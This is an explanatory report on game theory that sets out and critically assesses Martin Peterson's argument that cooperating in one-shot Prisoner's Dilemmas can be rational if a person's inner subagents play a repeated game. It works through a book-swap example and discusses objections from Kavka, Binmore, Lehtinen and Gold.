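# Martin Peterson's "inner struggle" argument for cooperating in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas

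## Why does standard game theory say to defect against a stranger, and what does repetition change?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. In its best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. On the standard view, a rational player therefore defects in a one-shot game, which the same players play once with no later dealings between them. Cooperation can be rational when the same players meet repeatedly. Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, defends cooperating with strangers in his "inner struggle" argument. He argued in 2015 that a single meeting with a stranger can belong to a repeated game.

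RAND Corporation researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game in early 1950, according to Steven Kuhn's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. In the version in Peterson's *Introduction* (2015), a district attorney questions two gangsters in separate rooms. If both confess, each gets ten years, and if both deny the charges, each gets two. If only one confesses, he serves one year and the other serves twenty. Each gangster shortens his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve ten years when they could have served two.

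### A swap with a stranger

The Prisoner's Dilemma can also be told as a story about trade, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought newcomers would find easier to follow. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), he imagines a buyer and a dealer who each leave a bag for the other at an agreed spot in a forest. They will never deal with each other again, and either can leave an empty bag.

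A swap of books by post works the same way. You and a stranger have each finished a novel the other would like to read, and you agree to post them on the same day. You know each other only by a post-box number, nobody else will hear how the swap went, and you will never be in touch again. Each of you has to decide whether to post the book (cooperate) or keep it (defect) without knowing the other's choice.

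Suppose you value your own book at 1 and the stranger's at 2, while the stranger values theirs at 1 and yours at 2. If you both post your books, each of you ends up with a book worth 2. If neither of you does, each keeps a book worth 1. If you keep yours and the stranger posts theirs, you have both books, worth 3, and the stranger has nothing. The payoffs follow a cap-swapping example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In each cell below, your payoff comes first.

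| | Stranger posts | Stranger keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **You post** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You keep** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label each payoff with a letter. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets *T*, the temptation (here 3), and the cooperator gets *S*, the sucker's payoff (0). If both cooperate, each gets *R*, the reward (2), and if both defect, each gets *P*, the punishment (1). Any game with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* for both players is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

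The payoffs have to include everything a player cares about. Someone who would feel bad about cheating, or who wants the stranger to enjoy the book, gets less than 3 from keeping it and may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. Pointing out that decent people post their books therefore does not solve the dilemma. The problem arises for players whose payoffs still fall in this order when such feelings are included.

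### The case for keeping the book

If the stranger posts their book, you get 3 by keeping yours and 2 by posting it. If the stranger keeps their book, you get 1 by keeping yours and 0 by posting it. Keeping your book gets you 1 more in both cases, so keeping dominates posting, which means it gives you a better result whatever the other player does.

The argument is hard to resist because it assumes so little. You do not have to guess how trustworthy the stranger is. If *q* is the chance that the stranger posts, then posting brings you 2*q* on average and keeping brings you 3*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + 2*q*, so keeping is better by 1 for every value of *q*. You also do not have to assume that the stranger is rational or know how the stranger values the books, because the only payoffs in the calculation are your own. The calculation does assume that *q* is the same whichever way you choose,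 and the arguments from superrationality and from playing against a copy of oneself both start from cases where that looks doubtful.

The stranger can reason the same way, so you both keep your books. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. If both of you post, either can move from 2 to 3 by keeping instead. If one posts and the other keeps, the one who posted can move from 0 to 1 by keeping. If both keep, neither can gain, because a player who switched to posting would drop from 1 to 0. But you each get 1 by keeping, when you could each have had 2 if you had both posted.

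You and the stranger can both see this, and you agreed to cooperate before either of you went to the post office, but the agreement did not change the payoffs. Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics for his work on conflict and cooperation, emphasizes this point. *War and Peace* (Aumann 2005) argues that players can reach the good outcome if they can make an enforceable contract, for instance in a country with courts, and that otherwise it is for practical purposes out of reach. No court will enforce your agreement about a paperback. Aumann's own contribution concerned how repeated play can substitute for a court.

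### When the same two people meet again

Suppose the swap goes well and the two of you make it monthly. Each month, each of you has a new book to offer, with the same values as before, and you both choose again, knowing what the other did in every earlier month. Because neither of you knows which month will be the last, this is an indefinitely repeated game. The continuation probability, written δ, is the chance that another round follows the present one. If δ is 0.9, there is a nine in ten chance of another swap after any given month.

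A strategy in this game is a plan for every future month, and it can make each month's choice depend on what happened before. The simplest strategy that includes a threat is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects once and then always defects. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the two did not settle into constant defection. In his comments on a draft of Flood's report, John Nash, the mathematician the equilibrium is named after, replied that this was no evidence about what it is rational to do in a single game. He also noted that grim trigger is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

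Whether it is one depends on δ. Say that the stranger is following grim trigger and that you are wondering whether to do the same. If you go on posting, you get 2 this month, 2 next month if there is a next month, and so on:

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

If you keep your book this month instead, you get 3 now. From then on the stranger keeps every book, and the best you can do is keep yours too, for 1 a month:

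3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Posting is at least as good as keeping when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. The same calculation applies in any later month you both reach, because the future looks the same from each one. Northwestern University's course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* work through it with the same payoffs.

Cheating gains you 1 now and loses you 1 in every later month that takes place. The expected number of later months is δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 when δ is one half, so at that point the expected loss equals the gain. If δ is 0.9, posting is worth 20 in total and cheating 12. If δ is 0.25, posting is worth about 2.7 and cheating about 3.3, so the threat is too weak to deter you.

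With letters in place of the numbers, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The top of the fraction is what a defector gains in the month of the defection. The bottom is the difference between the temptation payoff and the punishment payoff that follows. A larger gain from cheating therefore requires a longer expected future for cooperation to hold. In Aumann's example, one player can take 100 today instead of 10, but the other then makes sure that both get nothing forever. The fraction is 90/100, so cooperation fails unless δ is at least 0.9. Aumann reads δ as a measure of patience, so when δ is 0.9, a payoff one round away counts for 0.9 of the same payoff now. The mathematics is the same if δ is the chance of another round, and on both readings cooperation requires future payoffs to carry enough weight in the present decision.

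A Nash equilibrium doesn't show that the stranger would really punish you for ever, because players never have to carry out a threat that works. Game theorists therefore often apply a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that contain a mistake. Grim trigger as defined above narrowly fails this test. If you keep your book once, the stranger will keep theirs every month afterwards, but your own strategy still has you posting yours the next month, because the stranger has not yet defected against you. You would get 0 when you could have had 1. The Northwestern University notes fix this by having a defection by either player trigger defection by both. Each player's strategy is then a best reply to the other's even during the punishment, and the threshold stays at one half.

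A milder punishment can also sustain cooperation, but it requires a higher δ. If both players return to cooperating after two months of mutual defection, δ must be at least about 0.62. With three months of punishment, it must be at least about 0.54.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger in the book swap is one instance of a general result called the folk theorem. When future rounds matter enough, many outcomes of a repeated game are equilibria, including mutual cooperation. More exactly, any pattern of play that gives each player, on average, more than the others could hold that player down to can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) that for two players this holds even under the stricter test. As before, the players follow the pattern, and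 anyone who departs from it faces a punishment that outweighs the gain.

In the book swap, each player can guarantee an average of at least 1 a month by keeping their own book. Sufficiently patient players can therefore sustain any feasible pair of averages above 1, including unequal ones. For example, you might post every month while the stranger posts only two months in three, so that you average 4/3 and the stranger averages 7/3. Your average is still better than 1, so you have reason to accept this arrangement if the stranger will respond to any protest by never posting again.

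Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, for every value of δ. If the stranger will keep every book whatever you do, each book you post lowers your payoff by 1 and gets you nothing in return. Repetition therefore adds equilibria without removing the old one. The folk theorem shows that two rational people could cooperate month after month, each for their own benefit, but not that they will, or that you should post the first book when you don't know which strategy the stranger has in mind.

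Experiments support this. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 subjects played Prisoner's Dilemmas for money, most of them with a known chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that subjects in their fifteenth repeated game cooperated in the opening round about 20 per cent of the time when δ was roughly 0.1 and about 81 per cent when it was roughly 0.9. Among beginners the gap was much smaller, 49 against 62 per cent. Repetition matters, but people take time to respond to it, and Dal Bó and Fréchette stress that most subjects may still defect in games where cooperation is an equilibrium. They also found that people cooperate less when a sole cooperator stands to lose more. The sucker's payoff *S* does not appear in the threshold for δ because that calculation assumes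 that the other player is already following grim trigger. Real players cannot assume this, and they receive *S* if they cooperate while the other player defects.

### A known last round

Cooperation between strictly rational players depends on no round being known to be the last. Suppose you and the stranger agree at the outset on exactly twelve monthly swaps. In the twelfth month, there are no later swaps to consider, so you are playing a one-shot game and both of you keep your books. In the eleventh month, you both know that nothing you do can change what happens in the twelfth, so you have no reason to post your books then either. The same applies to the tenth month, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and on the standard assumptions it leaves defection in every round as the only equilibrium outcome, whether the series has twelve rounds or a thousand.

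Every real series may seem to have a last round of this kind, since nobody lives forever. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed in 1983 that the players need not know the exact length, because a commonly known upper limit is enough to start the argument. Kuhn replies that a game with a fixed δ has no upper limit, however unlikely a very long run may be. If δ instead shrinks over the years, the players can reason backwards only if each can work out the exact month in which the future stops being worth protecting and knows that the other has done so too, which is a lot to expect of two people swapping novels.

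Even when the end is fixed, the argument requires each player to be certain, after eleven months of faultless swaps, that the other will defect in the twelfth. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt changes the result. If a player thinks there is some chance that the other just copies the player's previous move, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. In experiments with a known last round, Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that subjects came to cooperate up to some threshold round, but that as they gained experience, their first defection came earlier, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

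### People who meet once

The argument from repetition does not apply to the original one-time swap. If you and the stranger will never deal with each other again, neither of you can punish the other the next month. δ is then zero, so the later months drop out of both sides of the inequality, leaving 2 for posting and 3 for keeping.

Some people who meet only once still have a reason to cooperate. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys several such cases. A seller on eBay may never see the same buyer twice, but a cheated buyer can leave a bad rating, and later buyers who read it may punish the seller by shopping elsewhere, which the cheated buyer cannot do alone. The book swap therefore has to use post-box numbers and silence, because a public rating would make each swap one round in a longer game between you and everyone who might read the rating.

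You might swap books by post with a hundred different strangers, each of whom knows nothing about your other swaps. Game theorists treat such a series as a hundred one-shot games, and the dominance argument for keeping your book applies to every one. Peterson claims that a meeting like this is nevertheless part of a repeated game. If he is right, that game's players must meet more than once, so they can't be you and the stranger.

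## How does Peterson get from conflict inside a person to cooperation with strangers?

On Peterson's account, the players who meet again are parts of a single person. *The inner struggle* (Peterson 2015) starts from Book IV of Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates and Glaucon discuss a thirsty man who wants to drink but also feels an urge not to. Socrates argues that the same part of a thing cannot act in opposite ways about the same object at the same time, so one part of the man's soul must be telling him to drink and another must be forbidding it. Plato divides the soul into three such parts: reason, spirit and appetite.

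In Peterson's game-theoretic reading of the passage, the man contains two subagents, one thirsty and one not. A subagent is a part of a person that the theory treats as a player with its own ranking of the options. These two rank drinking and not drinking in opposite orders, and the game between them determines whether the man drinks. Plato has the forbidding part master the other, but in Peterson's version neither part has to be in charge, because the decision depends on the structure of the game.

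Peterson calls this view the Platonic Theory of Subagents, though he doesn't argue that Plato held it. His goal, which he describes as modest, is to show that if we accept the theory, we should analyse the Prisoner's Dilemma differently. Someone who doubts that people have subagents could accept this conditional claim and still defect.

The thirsty man's conflict is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. He either drinks or doesn't, and each outcome is the best for one subagent and the worst for the other, so they have nothing to cooperate about. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires a compromise that both prefer to deadlock. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described an inner conflict of that kind more than twenty years before Peterson.

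### Kavka's internal Prisoner's Dilemma

Philosophers and economists often assume that one person's choices are easier to understand than a group's. If someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, a theorist can assign a number to each outcome so that the person always picks the option with the highest expected number. These numbers seem to measure what the person values. *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (Kavka 1991) questioned whether individual choice is that simple. It suggested that a person's different concerns may settle a decision as if they were separate rational players, each pursuing its own ranking of the outcomes.

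Kuhn explains the idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the example of a hungry person buying a snack. The options are chocolate gelato, orange sherbet, a granola bar and nothing. The person's health-conscious subagent, which Kuhn names Arnold, ranks them granola, sherbet, nothing, gelato. The taste-conscious subagent, Eppie, ranks them gelato, sherbet, nothing, granola. Each can insist on its favourite or acquiesce to a compromise. If both acquiesce, the person buys sherbet. If only one insists, the person buys that subagent's favourite, and if both insist, the person buys nothing.

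Kuhn gives only the rankings. Scoring each one from 3 for the favourite down to 0 for the last choice produces this table, with Arnold's payoff first:

| | Eppie acquiesces | Eppie insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Arnold acquiesces** | Sherbet: 2, 2 | Gelato: 0, 3 |
| **Arnold insists** | Granola: 3, 0 | Nothing: 1, 1 |

If Eppie acquiesces, Arnold gets granola by insisting and sherbet by acquiescing, and prefers granola. If Eppie insists, Arnold gets nothing by insisting and gelato by acquiescing, and prefers getting nothing. So insisting is better for Arnold either way. It is also better for Eppie, who prefers gelato to sherbet when Arnold acquiesces, and getting nothing to getting granola when Arnold insists. Both therefore insist, and the person gets nothing, although both subagents would have preferred sherbet. The payoffs are the same as in the book swap, with insisting in place of keeping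 the book.

Kuhn also mentions a more conventional picture, in which a person ranks the options by a weighted average of the values that the subagents place on each. With the scores above and equal weights, sherbet gets 2, gelato and granola get 1.5 each, and buying nothing gets 1. Granola ranks first if health gets more than two thirds of the weight, and gelato ranks first if taste does. But no weights make buying nothing the best option, because it always scores 1 and sherbet always scores 2. The game between the subagents can therefore produce a decision that averaging their values never would.

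This limits what an observer can learn from someone's choices. An economist who watched the person leave without a snack might infer that the person preferred nothing to sherbet, which would be wrong about both subagents. Choices partly reflect what Kavka, quoted by Kuhn, calls "the structure of inner conflict". Kavka later defended the idea in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated* (1993).

### Players who come back

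Kavka's example shows how inner conflict can lead to a bad decision. If the person buys a snack only once, Arnold and Eppie are in a one-shot game, and each does better by insisting. But most people get hungry again the next day and still care about both health and taste, so Arnold and Eppie are in a repeated game, in which either can punish the other for insisting. They could settle on sherbet every day for the same reason that two people who swap books every month could keep posting them.

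Dividing a person up this way matters to the argument because other divisions would not give players who meet again. Kuhn also describes a case that the philosopher Warren Quinn developed from an example of Derek Parfit's. A medical device passes an electric current through a patient's body, and every day for ten years the patient can turn it up by one setting for a thousand dollars. The patient can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so it seems rational to take the money each day. By the end, the pain is so great that a rational person would give up all their wealth to return to the first setting.

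The players in that case are the same person at different times. Monday's patient chooses only once, so Tuesday's patient cannot punish them in a later round. But a concern for health can take part in both Monday's decision and Tuesday's. Peterson's argument requires subagents that last from one decision to the next.

### The argument in steps

Two kinds of game are involved. The internal game is the one a person's subagents play against one another, and its result is what the person does. The external game is the one between whole persons, such as the book swap. Set out in steps, Peterson's argument runs roughly as follows:

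1. A person consists of subagents, each with its own ranking of the options.
2. What the person does is the result of an internal game among those subagents.
3. An external game, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma with a stranger, can be described as part of an internal game.
4. The same subagents will probably meet again in later games with a similar structure.
5. So a Prisoner's Dilemma that two people play only once can be modelled as an indefinitely repeated one among subagents.
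6. Mutual cooperation is among the equilibria of an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so it can be rational to cooperate with a stranger you will never meet again.

The numbered steps are a reconstruction from several texts. Peterson's chapter opens with the claims that people have subagents and that their actions result from an internal game, which together make up the Platonic Theory of Subagents. The claim that external games can be parts of internal ones comes from a summary by the philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen. *Book review* (van Basshuysen 2017), which discusses the whole collection containing the chapter, also reports the claim that the subagents are likely to meet again. Kuhn and van Basshuysen both report the conclusion that a seemingly one-shot game can be treated as an indefinitely repeated one.

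The last step uses the standard theory of repeated games. Kuhn says that Peterson redescribes the game so that strategies leading to mutual cooperation are among the equilibria. The index of *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 2015 collection that Peterson edited, fits that account. Peterson's chapter begins on page 199, and the index lists the folk theorem on pages 204 and 209, grim trigger on page 208 and tit-for-tat on page 209. Tit-for-tat means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

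Kuhn and van Basshuysen describe the repetition slightly differently. Kuhn starts from a series of anonymous games, like the book swaps with a hundred different strangers. On Peterson's view, as Kuhn reports it, these may be better seen as one long game, because the same subagents make the decision each time. In van Basshuysen's summary, the subagents only have to meet again in games of similar structure, which need not all be swaps with strangers. Someone who swapped books only once might still feel the same two concerns conflict over a tip or a borrowed umbrella. This wider description gives the subagents more chances to meet, so δ, the continuation probability, can more easily be high.

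As Kuhn and van Basshuysen present it, Peterson's argument keeps equilibrium as the usual standard of rational play and changes the description of who is playing. Van Basshuysen groups Peterson with two other contributors to the collection who think that cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational, David Gauthier and Giacomo Bonanno. Gauthier rejects the equilibrium standard. He thinks that rational players should aim for an outcome that cannot be improved for one of them without making another worse off, and mutual defection fails that test. Bonanno's argument depends on a player's beliefs about what the other will do if she cooperates.

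### A worked example

The book swap can show how the steps fit together, though the example below is a reconstruction, not one of Peterson's. In the original swap you could only post your book or keep it, which gives two subagents as little room for compromise as the thirsty man had. Suppose you can also add a second book to the parcel as a present, or write to the stranger in time to call the swap off.

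Your acquisitive subagent cares only about what you end up with, while your generous subagent cares about treating the stranger well. Assume both expect the stranger to post a book unless you call off the swap.

The acquisitive subagent's payoffs follow from the values of the books. As before, keeping your book while the stranger posts theirs is worth 3, an ordinary swap 2, and calling it off 1. Sending the present is worth 0 if the second book is worth 2 to you, because giving it away cancels out the value of the book you receive. The generous subagent ranks sending the present first (3), followed by the ordinary swap (2), calling it off honestly (1), and cheating the stranger (0).

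As with the snack, each subagent can insist or acquiesce. The acquisitive subagent's payoff comes first:

| | Generous subagent acquiesces | Generous subagent insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Acquisitive subagent acquiesces** | Post the book: 2, 2 | Post it with a present: 0, 3 |
| **Acquisitive subagent insists** | Keep the book: 3, 0 | Call off the swap: 1, 1 |

If this were the only such decision you would ever make, both subagents would insist and you would call off the swap. Now suppose that after each swap there is a nine in ten chance of another decision like it, probably with a different stranger. Then δ is 0.9 for your subagents. You still have no chance of meeting this particular stranger again, but that no longer determines whether you go through with the swap, because the stranger is not a player in the internal game.

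Suppose both subagents follow grim trigger and treat insisting as defection. The payoffs and δ are the same as in the monthly swaps, so the totals are too. Each subagent gets 20 by keeping to the compromise and 12 by breaking it, whether it insists on keeping your book or on making you send a present.

So neither subagent has a reason to break the compromise. In this equilibrium, you post your book without a present to a stranger who could never have punished you for keeping it.

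If you cheat, one of your own subagents punishes you. The stranger who loses out when you keep your book can do nothing about it, and post-box numbers and silence hide what you did from other people. But you remember it, and the next time you arrange a swap, the generous subagent no longer goes along with the compromise. You call off that swap and all the later ones, and each time you are left with a book worth 1 when you could have had one worth 2.

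Grim trigger is a harsh rule for a person to live by, since one lapse ends the compromise for good. Under tit-for-tat, a lapse can do much less harm. Suppose the acquisitive subagent insists once, so that you cheat the first stranger, and then goes back to acquiescing. In the next swap the generous subagent copies the earlier insistence and gets its way, so you send the second stranger a present. After that you return to ordinary swaps. The acquisitive subagent gets 3, then 0, then 2 each time, which is worth 3 + 0 + 2(0.9)²/(1 − 0.9) = 19.2. That is 0.8 less than it would have got by keeping to the compromise, so even a single lapse leaves it slightly worse off. Cheating in every swap would again be worth 12.

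Your subagents cooperate with each other by acquiescing, and you cooperate with the stranger by posting the book. These coincide in the example because posting is the compromise between your subagents. The argument depends on the subagents' compromise also being the act that cooperates with the stranger.

The stranger may also have subagents that have reached a similar compromise. If so, you both post your books and each get the 2 that the dominance argument seemed to rule out. Each of you would cooperate to keep up an arrangement with yourself, and the two arrangements would just happen to apply to the same swap. When the same two people swap every month and each could retaliate, by contrast, each cooperates in response to the other.

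Kuhn leaves open whether this is a plausible account of individual people. He finds it more suggestive for corporations and governments, whose internal disputes are often public. A government might negotiate once with a small country it doesn't expect to deal with again. Its trade ministry might want to drive a hard bargain while its foreign ministry wants to be generous. The two ministries will still have to work together on the next agreement, whichever country it is with.

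## Does the argument work?

It isn't obvious that your wish to own more books can be a player in a game, because it can't refuse an agreement the way a trade minister can. *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?* (Moreh 1993), a short comment on Kavka's article, questions whether such inner games exist. Kavka defended them in the same issue of *Economics and Philosophy*.

One reason for the doubt, which is this report's analysis and not Moreh's, is that equilibrium reasoning assumes each player could change strategy alone. The stranger clearly could, by walking to the post office instead of staying at home. It is much less clear what it would mean for your acquisitive subagent to stop insisting while everything else about you stayed the same, and an observer sees only whether you post the book.

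A simpler account may explain this behaviour. Suppose you rank your options by a weighted average of how much your acquisitive and generous sides value them. The scores match those in the snack example, so posting the book ranks first unless one side has more than two thirds of the weight. A fairly balanced person would therefore post it the first time, even without a threat or later swaps.

Kavka's reply to the general worry, at least as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, could rest on the words "as if". People may settle their inner conflicts as if rational subagents were playing a game, and such a model should be judged by its predictions. The game and the average make different predictions, since only the game can end in a cancelled swap. If people sometimes abandon a plan that every side of them preferred to nothing, only the game explains why.

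The idea that the inner players persist also has some intuitive support. The forum post *towards sub agent dynamics and conflict* imagines a man called Bob, whose concern for animals conflicts with his wish not to be rude to his family. Whichever preference loses, Bob feels guilty and may make up for it later, perhaps by giving to an animal charity. Peterson needs losing preferences to come back in this way. But Bob is an invented case, and averaging could also explain his behavior if neglecting one value makes the next chance to serve it count for more.

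An "as if" model might also predict that you will post the book but give you no reason to do so. Peterson can set these objections aside because his claim is conditional, but his conclusion then applies only to people whose decisions really work the way he describes.

### A compromise at the stranger's expense

Even if people have subagents, an agreement among them may be bad for other people. The following counterexample is also this report's own analysis, not a published criticism.

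Suppose no part of you cares about the stranger. Your thrifty subagent wants to save money, and your comfort-loving subagent wants pleasant evenings. You have packed your book but could still keep it, and the stranger's book will arrive either way. The thrifty subagent would most like to keep your book and sell both books immediately. The comfort-loving one would most like to keep both and buy an armchair to read them in, which costs more than the books are worth. They could compromise by keeping both books, reading them and then selling them. If neither gives way, you never decide what to do with a second book, and you send the parcel as agreed.

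Thrift's payoff comes first:

| | Comfort acquiesces | Comfort insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Thrift acquiesces** | Keep both, read them, then sell: 2, 2 | Keep both and buy the armchair: 0, 3 |
| **Thrift insists** | Keep both and sell at once: 3, 0 | Post the book: 1, 1 |

Thrift would rather post the book than pay for the armchair. Comfort would rather post it and have the stranger's book to read than sell both books unread. The two subagents therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. If they meet only once, both insist and the stranger gets the book. If they meet repeatedly and δ is 0.9, grim trigger sustains the compromise as before, so the subagents cooperate with each other and you cheat every stranger you deal with.

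The argument therefore needs another premise, that at least one subagent favours the cooperative act over cheating. That isn't enough, because a mildly generous subagent might settle for sending a copy with some pages missing. The subagents' compromise must be to post the complete book, and each must prefer this to deadlock.

Peterson's defenders can accept the premise. According to van Basshuysen, Peterson claims that cooperation can be rational, though it may not always be, and one suitable kind of person is enough to make that true. Most people probably have some concern about cheating. The generous subagent also doesn't explain the cooperation alone, since in the earlier example you posted the book only because the two subagents would meet again.

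With the added premise, the argument applies to fewer people. The dominance argument for keeping the book applies to anyone with the right payoffs, however selfish or kind. But if someone's subagents are all like thrift and comfort, Peterson's argument gives them no reason to cooperate.

### Which equilibrium?

In his subtitle, Peterson promises to explain why you *should* cooperate with people you will never meet again. But the folk theorem allows many equilibria, including one in which your subagents are in permanent conflict and you call off every swap.

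Van Basshuysen doesn't press this point against Peterson, but he describes two standards of rationality that illustrate it. For the economist Ken Binmore, every equilibrium strategy is rational, including those that leave everyone worse off. By that standard, posting the book and a lifetime of cancelled swaps are both rational. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten instead developed a theory in 1988 that selects one equilibrium in every game as rational. Peterson would need a theory like theirs to get from "can" to "should", and it would have to select the right equilibrium. Van Basshuysen notes that theirs may select one that is worse for all the players than another.

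Your subagents could also take turns. Suppose the acquisitive subagent gets its way in the first swap, the generous one in the second, and so on, with a return to permanent deadlock if either breaks the pattern. You would then cheat every other stranger and send presents to the rest. When δ is 0.9, this pattern is worth about 15.8 to the acquisitive subagent and 14.2 to the generous one, while deadlock is worth 10 to each. Neither gains by breaking the pattern, so it is an equilibrium.

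A person's history can make a bad equilibrium hard to leave. The forum post *On Defecting On Yourself* discusses the psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory of addiction as a Prisoner's Dilemma between a person's present and future selves. A drinker who binges today has less reason to believe that he will stop tomorrow, because tomorrow's self will probably behave much as today's did. In the two equilibria the post describes, he either gives up drink for good or always gives in, which at least spares him the misery of a failed attempt to stop. Peterson's subagents, unlike the drinker's selves, do not exist at different times, but their expectations could keep them in a bad equilibrium in a similar way. After ten cancelled swaps, your generous subagent has little reason to expect the acquisitive one to give way in the eleventh.

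A long future helps, because it makes trust a cheap gamble. Suppose one subagent thinks there is a chance *p* that the other follows grim trigger, and that otherwise the other always insists. When δ is 0.9, following grim trigger is worth 20 if the other does the same, and 9 if the other always insists. Always insisting is worth 12 and 10. Following grim trigger is therefore at least as good when

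20*p* + 9(1 − *p*) ≥ 12*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≥ 1/9. A subagent that sees more than a one in nine chance of a cooperative partner does better to try the compromise. This calculation allows each subagent only two strategies, and it offers little to someone whose past has pushed *p* close to zero. It does give many people a reason to prefer the cooperative equilibrium, which the folk theorem alone does not.

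#### Reasoning as a team

A more ambitious reply changes the question the subagents ask. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, treats a person's selves at successive times as a team. In her example, a smoker's self on each day would most like to smoke that day and have all the later selves abstain. If each self asks "What should I do now?", it smokes. A self that uses team reasoning instead asks what the person should do over time. It picks, from the combinations of actions open to the whole team, the one whose result the team most wants, and does its part.

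Gold applies this to selves at different times, but subagents could reason the same way. Acting as a team, the acquisitive and generous subagents would compare all four cells of their table. Both prefer posting the book to calling off the swap, so the team would not call it off. If the team gives their payoffs equal weight, it chooses posting the book, because their payoffs then total 4, compared with 3 each for keeping the book and sending a present.

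None of this depends on δ, because a team would choose the compromise even if its members never met again. Subagents who always reason as a team therefore don't need Peterson's repeated game. The inner game may not be needed at all. The theory of team reasoning began with groups of people, and if you and the stranger both asked "What should we do?", you could both conclude that you should post your books.

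Even if team reasoning explains why your subagents settle on the good equilibrium, Peterson could still argue that repetition helps keep them there. Team reasoning depends on what Gold calls framing, the set of concepts a person uses when thinking about a decision, because you have to see the choice as one for the team. Gold suggests that people may naturally think of themselves as lasting over time, which would make teamwork within a person easier than teamwork with someone known only by a post-box number. But she also thinks that temptation draws attention to conflicting interests, which may make people stop seeing the choice as the team's. When that happens, the prospect of later rounds still gives each subagent a selfish reason to keep to the compromise.

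Gold cites experiments by Daniel Bartels and colleagues in which people who felt more connected to their future selves were more patient, and strengthening that feeling increased their patience. Gold cautions that these results might reflect greater concern for one's future selves rather than a sense of acting with them as a team. Either would help Peterson's argument, because more patient subagents have a higher δ.

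### Payoffs that already include everything

In *Why all the fuss?*, the opening chapter of the collection that contains Peterson's, Binmore (2015) calls the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial and argues that attempts to refute it are fallacious. His defence of defection relies on the revealed-preference view, on which the payoffs record what a player would choose.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes Binmore's reasoning at length. It would apply to the book swap as follows. If you would keep your book knowing that the stranger had posted theirs, a theorist gives keeping the higher number in that column. If you would also keep your book knowing that the stranger had kept theirs, keeping gets the higher number in that column too. Consistency then requires you to keep your book when you don't know what the stranger did, so someone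 who posts their book was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

This is awkward for Peterson. In the worked example, you post your book even though your subagents expect the stranger's to arrive. Binmore would therefore give posting the higher payoff in the column where the stranger posts, so the table would no longer describe a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Lehtinen, a philosopher, rejects this use of revealed preference. Players choose only their own strategies, so they never choose among all the outcomes. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy can propose to Elizabeth but cannot choose whether she accepts, so no choice of his could define whether he prefers her accepting or refusing. Lehtinen adds that if theorists may ask what players would choose in hypothetical situations, they should also ask about a choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both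 players would choose mutual cooperation. He still thinks that players in a real Prisoner's Dilemma should defect, because he finds the dominance argument compelling in its own right. Refuting Binmore's definition would therefore not be enough to save Peterson's argument.

According to the index of *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, Peterson's chapter mentions Binmore on page 210 and revealed preference on page 211. A reply can be reconstructed from the premises of Peterson's theory: a divided person has no single set of payoffs to reveal. Kuhn's hungry shopper buys nothing when all the snacks, including sherbet, are on offer, but buys sherbet when it is the only snack, because both subagents want it. No single ranking fits both choices, and theorists need one before they can assign payoffs. Lehtinen explains that Binmore's approach leaves theorists unable to analyse a game between inconsistent players.

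The reply creates a problem for Peterson. If you have no payoffs as a whole person, then you and the stranger are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma as whole persons, and Peterson can't say that it is rational for you to cooperate in one. If you do have such payoffs, and keeping the book gives you the higher one whatever the stranger does, the dominance argument applies to you.

Peterson could avoid the choice by counting only books in the external table. You would then be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with respect to books, and other concerns could lead you to post. Binmore could accept that. According to van Basshuysen, Hausman makes a similar point in his chapter of the collection, that in many experiments the listed payoffs are sums of money, and players who also care about other things may only seem to be choosing a dominated strategy.

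Peterson's theory would still add something to the familiar remark that decent people post their books. Suppose your acquisitive side has 80 per cent of the weight. The weighted average payoff is 2.4 for keeping your book and 2 for posting it, so you keep it. In the internal game, however, each subagent compares only its own payoffs, and the compromise holds for any δ of at least one half. A mostly acquisitive person could therefore still treat strangers honestly, provided that the generous side can retaliate in later decisions.

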